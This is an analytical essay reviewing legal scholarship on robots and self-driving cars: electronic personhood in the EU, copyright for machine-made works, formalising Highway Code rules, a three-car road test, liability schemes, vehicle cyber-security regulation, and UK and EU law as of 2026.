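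European politicians were more willing to consider treating machines as persons. In January 2017, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee approved a report on robots by 17 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). It proposed that the EU consider, in the long term, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" to clarify who is responsible for damage. Mady Delvaux, who wrote the report, told Weng in the interview *A European perspective on robot law* that this was an option for "a second step", after rules for more urgent problems such as drones and self-driving cars.

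The full Parliament adopted a resolution along these lines later that year. In *The Future's Already Here*, their introduction to *Future Law*, Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja (2020) remark on how unusual it is for a legal document to begin with Frankenstein's monster. The European Parliament (2017) also stated in the resolution that developers must be prepared to accept legal liability for the quality of their technology.

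The case for electronic persons is that a robot which learns may cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular mistake by its maker or owner. Companies show that the law can hold non-humans responsible, but a company usually has assets, and a robot has none unless somebody provides them. An insurer or a compensation fund can pay the victim whether or not the robot is a person. Personhood could even make things worse, by letting a manufacturer shift its liability onto a machine with no money. In April 2018 a group of AI and robotics experts published an open letter against the proposal.

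The EU has not created electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU's newer laws treat robots as products. Mahler (2024) explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the Machinery Regulation sets safety rules for robots that act autonomously or change their own behaviour. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product, so anyone harmed by defective software can claim against its manufacturer.

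### Machines as authors and readers

Copyright also raises the question of machines' legal status, because it normally protects the work of human authors. In *A fourth law of robotics?*, Schafer, Komuves and colleagues (2015) consider how to regulate copyright once robots both produce and consume art. They draw on Jon Bing, a Norwegian pioneer of computers and law who also wrote science fiction.

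In his summary of the wider project for the copyright research centre CREATe, Schafer describes two bad outcomes. If the law doesn't protect what a machine produces, companies may not invest in the technology. If it treats the machine exactly like a human creator, it protects too much. In Europe, copyright in a song generally lasts until 70 years after the composer's death, and a program might produce 10,000 songs a day. Its owner could send automated demands for payment to any songwriter whose tune resembled one of them. Schafer worries about such "speculative invoicing". A short period of protection for whoever paid for the machine would avoid both extremes without making the machine an author.

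Robots also use other people's work, for instance when a care robot reads to the children it looks after. Schafer's team modelled how copyright interacts with data protection and disability discrimination law, to help engineers build robots that respect copyright by design. He thinks that copy protection software, which consumers have long disliked, could be put to better use helping owners make sure their robots act lawfully. But legal reasoning depends heavily on context, and a robot allowed to read a book aloud to one blind patient at home might not be allowed to broadcast it to a whole ward. Schafer counts the interaction between copyright and other fields of law among the problems the project left open.

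## Self-driving cars: obeying traffic law and answering for accidents

### Rules for makers and rules for drivers

Schafer's work on cars, like his work on copyright, aims to help engineers build machines that act lawfully. Traffic law makes this difficult because it gives manufacturers and drivers different duties. Technical rules tell manufacturers in detail how to build brakes, but their engineers don't need to know when to brake. Drivers must use the brakes with "due care and attention", which means stopping for a child who runs into the road but not stopping dead on a motorway for no reason, and they can do this without knowing how brakes work.

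When software does the driving, engineers need to know both the technical rules for manufacturers and the rules of conduct for drivers. In *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, McLachlan, Schafer and their co-authors call the mismatch between the precise technical rules and the vague conduct rules a "semantic-normative gap". The technical rules are fairly easy to formalise, but a car could comply with all of them and still drive dangerously. The conduct rules describe good driving, but they are hard to formalise and some assume a human body. For example, Rule 161 of the Highway Code, the official guide to British road rules, tells drivers to use their mirrors throughout a journey, but a car with rear-facing sensors may not need mirrors.

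Some researchers want the car itself to reason about the law as it drives. Henry Prakken, for example, has worked on formalising the Dutch traffic code. McLachlan, Schafer and their co-authors object that the languages best suited to legal rules are not the ones that run cars, and that legal reasoning takes too much computing for split-second decisions. They would rather put the reasoning into the software that engineers use to design the car. They take as their model SmarterPrivacy, a German project on electricity grids. If an engineer's design would send customers' credit data to the electricity supplier without their consent, the program warns her that this breaks data protection law. Schafer and his co-authors compare the program to a more intelligent Clippy, the paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office.

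A car is a harder case than a grid because many suppliers each design one part, and parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The car's sensors may also keep learning, and the law may change. The authors therefore combine fixed rules with Bayesian networks, which can handle uncertainty, and with diagrams that suppliers can share.

The drawback of advising the engineer instead of the car is that a design tool can warn only about the design it is given, while open-textured rules still apply when something unforeseen happens. If a mattress falls off the lorry ahead, for example, the car has to respond without the tool's legal advice.

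### Seat belts as a formula

The authors restate each rule in structured English, turn it into Boolean logic (formulas whose parts are either true or false) and draw it as a diagram. They then look up what the manufacturer offers and test the car. Rule 99, on seat belts, is a simple case. Let A mean that the rule covers the occupant, as it covers every adult, and let C mean that no belt is available. Then:

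- duty to wear a belt = A ∧ ¬C ("A and not C")
- no belt to wear = A ∧ C

An adult in an ordinary car must wear a belt, because A is true and C is false. In a vintage car without belts, A and C are both true, so she has no such duty. The flow diagram, called a Lawmap, shows the decisions that a legal rule requires. An engineer can follow it without reading any formulas.

This formula is incomplete because Rule 99 also exempts people with a medical certificate, and van drivers who travel less than 50 metres to make a delivery. A programmer can add an exemption E and write A ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬E, but the car's sensors can only detect whether a seat belt is buckled, not whether someone has a certificate. The authors accept elsewhere in the paper that a strict system would need a human override for such people.

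Vague words cause more trouble. Rule 103 tells drivers to signal before they turn or stop, unless the signal would mislead others. The authors' formula has the same shape as the one for seat belts, with C now standing for "a signal would be misleading". It is correct, but a programmer can't use it until somebody explains when a signal misleads. In the authors' one example, a driver who wants to pull in just past a side road should wait to signal until she has passed it, or others may expect her to turn into it. Every other case needs its own description, because C is as vague as the wording of the rule.

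The equations for children contain a mistake. If a two-year-old is in a taxi that has no child seat, one equation allows the child to travel unrestrained, while another requires an adult belt. The second equation treats "aged three or over" and "under 14" as alternatives, although the English version requires both. A Bayesian network built for these rules was checked against the equations, which could not reveal an error in the equations themselves, but a lawyer who compared the equations with the English version would find it in minutes.

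The driver must also make sure that children wear their belts. McLachlan, Schafer and their co-authors ask who takes on this duty when nobody is driving. The car could check the belts and stop if one is unfastened, or the duty could pass to a responsible adult among the passengers. The authors leave the choice to the legislator. If a nine-year-old travels alone, only the car or the company that runs it could carry out the duty. But a car that stops on a fast road because she has unbuckled her belt may put her in greater danger.

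### Three cars around London

The authors spent three weeks testing three cars in and around London. All three had driver assistance systems, which are functions that warn the driver or take over part of the driving, such as lane keeping. None was driverless. The paper counts 23 Highway Code rules, though the ranges it lists add up to 24, and breaks them down into 28 requirements:

| Car | Met | Failed | Function not fitted |
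|---|---|---|---|
| Vauxhall Insignia (2018) | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| Mitsubishi Shogun Sport (2019) | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| BMW 740Li (2020) | 15 | 13 | 0 |

Some failures were errors of perception. The BMW read the same 30 mph sign as 80 every time it passed. It only displayed the figure, but a car that acted on it would have driven 50 mph over the limit in a residential street. The authors think the camera's reading had overridden the correct figure from the map. A formalised rule would have helped here, because no British road has a limit above 70 mph and a single line of code could have rejected the reading.

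The BMW also never correctly identified a pedestrian. In 30% of cases it classified the pedestrian as a small stationary vehicle, and otherwise it detected nothing. The Vauxhall usually recognised pedestrians but rarely braked in time to avoid touching the testers' padded mannequin. The Mitsubishi braked so early and so hard that its passengers complained.

Other failures had more to do with the law. The BMW would change lanes across a double solid centre line, and it did not return to the left-hand lane unless the driver told it to. The manufacturers had designed several assistance functions not to start when frost covered their sensors, but no car detected snow on its roof or a hidden number plate, even though the law requires both to be clear for the sake of other people.

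Three cars are a very small sample, and the paper rarely gives the number of trials, so readers cannot tell whether "30%" means three cases out of ten or thirty out of a hundred. According to the text, the BMW recognised fixed stop signs, but the table records a failure. The manufacturers had also left many of these duties to the human driver, so some of the "failures" were in tasks the cars were never meant to do.

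Fully driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but not yet in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). San Francisco's former transport director questions the operators' safety claims, according to the same report.

McLachlan, Schafer and their co-authors conclude that such systems will be unable to obey every current road rule strictly, and they mention suggestions that cars may need to learn "strategic rule breaking". The road test of three driver assistance systems cannot show that strict compliance is impossible, but the case for some flexibility is good even without that evidence. A British driver who creeps past a red light to let an ambulance through breaks the law, but few people waiting for that ambulance would want a car to stay in its way.

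### Who should pay

If a car acts on the misread sign and injures a cyclist, some writers would make its owner strictly liable, so she would pay even if she did nothing wrong. They expect self-driving cars to become so reliable that manufacturers should not have to bear the risk. The 2021 paper objects that the owner would first have to fight her insurer, and one or both would then have to sue the manufacturer, so the cyclist might wait years for compensation.

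This objection is weaker than it looks because German law, which already makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault, also requires insurance and lets the injured person claim directly from the insurer. The insurer and the manufacturer can then argue for years without delaying the cyclist's compensation. A better objection is that the owner could not have prevented the error, while the manufacturer could.

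The 2021 paper supports a scheme by the legal writer J. K. Gurney, in which liability depends on the person in the driving seat. If a disability prevents her from taking over, the manufacturer pays. If she was distracted and relied on the system, the manufacturer pays at least part. If she seemed attentive, she alone is liable. This gives her a reason to look distracted, which a safety rule should not do.

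*The Self-Driving Car* (McLachlan, Kyrimi and colleagues, 2022), a literature review that Schafer co-wrote, describes other proposals. Many writers would presume that the manufacturer is liable, so that the cyclist need not work out which of several companies made the mistake. Some want a no-fault fund, which would pay him at once and which manufacturers could finance. One would instead shield manufacturers from liability, as American law shields vaccine makers, which the review calls "incredible". A fund is probably best for victims, but it does little for safety unless companies whose cars crash more often pay more into it.

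The review began with 1,395 papers. McLachlan and colleagues excluded those that were published before 2016, were not in English or did not deal with law or policy, which left 153. They then used a scoring system and a full reading to narrow these to 41, of which 66% discuss the difficulty of resolving liability. They conclude that legal scholars focus too much on blame and should consider a wider range of issues, such as privacy and hacking.

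The figure doesn't quite support this. The search required the word "law" or "legislation", and a paper scored points for discussing existing laws and the need for new ones, so liability was likely to come up often. A paper can also mention liability and still discuss other subjects, and 49% of the papers also consider hacking.

The review's criticism of the claimed benefits is more convincing. Improved road safety is a claimed benefit in 63% of the papers, but only four of the 41 describe some or all of the benefits as uncertain. Some cite newspapers, or reports by government departments and consultancies that use words like "could" and "might". Driverless taxis have since made it possible to test such claims, though the London Assembly Transport Committee is not convinced that results from American cities will hold on London's more complex roads.

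### Hackers and steam boilers

A car that drives safely can still do harm if someone else takes control of it. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with the steering and brakes of a Jeep from several kilometres away, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In January 2021 WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules, published a regulation on cyber security, which McLachlan, Schafer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tempting the Fate of the furious*. A manufacturer must first show that it manages security risks throughout its organisation and supply chain. It must also have a safe way to update software and a record of the versions its cars use. It can then get approval for a particular type of car by documenting the weaknesses it has found and its tests of the remedies.

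The national authority first checks these documents, and its own tests need only confirm that the manufacturer has done what it described. A company can therefore leave out a weakness it has not yet fixed. In the paper's words, manufacturers partly "mark their own homework". McLachlan and colleagues want the authorities to test each type much more thoroughly, and suggest inspecting software versions at the annual roadworthiness check.

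They also doubt that the regulation addresses the right danger. They found no case outside a demonstration in which a stranger had taken control of a moving car. The actual crimes were more ordinary: an Australian mechanic used a Land Rover app to track his former girlfriend's car, and a man in Britain stole Mercedes cars after programming new keys for them.

The paper borrows the term "wishful worries" from the historian David Brock for problems it would be nice to have. A film about an army of hacked driverless cars, for example, assumes that driverless cars work. It adds the term "comforting worries" for problems that are real but have an easy remedy. Hackers got into the Jeep through its entertainment system. A software patch fixes that flaw, but it also lets everyone avoid asking whether a car's entertainment system should be connected to its brakes at all.

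Public fear has misdirected safety efforts before. In 1824 the wrought-iron boilers of the American steamboat *Aetna* exploded and killed thirteen people. The public concluded that copper boilers were safe even at high pressure, though scientists were coming to believe otherwise, and this seems to have delayed the use of wrought iron, the safer material.

The comparison is a good warning against trusting a certificate too much. But the lack of remote attacks before 2022 is weak evidence about the risk today, because there were hardly any driverless cars to attack then. A fleet of identical taxis that all take instructions over a network is a much more attractive target than one family's Jeep.

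### British and EU law in late 2026

Britain relies on insurance to compensate victims. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force (Simmons & Simmons, *Liability to Licensing*, 2026). If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. This avoids the delay that worried McLachlan, Schafer and their co-authors. An owner may have to repay the insurer if she failed to install an update that she should have known was critical to safety.

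The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to drive itself only if it can travel "safely" and "legally" while nobody watches the road. "Legally" means with an "acceptably low risk" of a traffic infraction, which fits the argument in the 2021 paper that perfect obedience is too much to ask. However, the government may suspend a car's authorisation over a single infraction. The safety principles must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is the old vague duty of drivers, but a company must now make sure that the car meets it. The Act therefore leaves the semantic-normative gap open for the company to deal with.

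Criminal liability is harder to reassign than compensation, because an insurer can pay damages for someone else but cannot serve their prison sentence. Under the 2024 Act, a "user-in-charge" is someone who could drive but has left the driving to the software. With some exceptions, she is not criminally liable for how the car drives, though she carries a burden of proof if she relies on this immunity in court. The company faces fines and other civil sanctions. It commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. That could deter some of the concealment that the cyber security paper warns of. The old offence of tampering with a vehicle now also covers software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

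In other respects, the user-in-charge remains liable as a driver, so she would probably keep the duty to check children's belts. A driverless taxi has no user-in-charge. Ministers could settle the matter by regulation, because the Act lets them amend older traffic laws.

Much of the Act still had no practical effect in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The government cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect, and its consultation on them ran until 9 September. A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services opened on 15 May, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September under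 ordinary private hire rules. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and remains legally responsible, even while the software drives.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive places more responsibility on the manufacturer, who is liable for a defective product even if they were not careless. A missing security update can count as a defect. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect was likely. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the rules into national law, and the rules apply only to products that reach the market after that date. They do not bind Britain, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's older directive.

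Schafer's three co-authored papers on self-driving cars predate the 2024 Act and the revised directive, and they deal with criminal liability only in passing. Eight of the 41 papers covered in the literature review discuss crimes involving self-driving cars, such as a user instructing one to help with a murder. According to the 2021 paper, if a car had acted on the misread sign, the person in the driving seat would have been held responsible under the law of the time. Under the 2024 Act, that person would normally be immune from prosecution for the speeding, provided that the government had authorised the car to drive itself and the immunity was in force.
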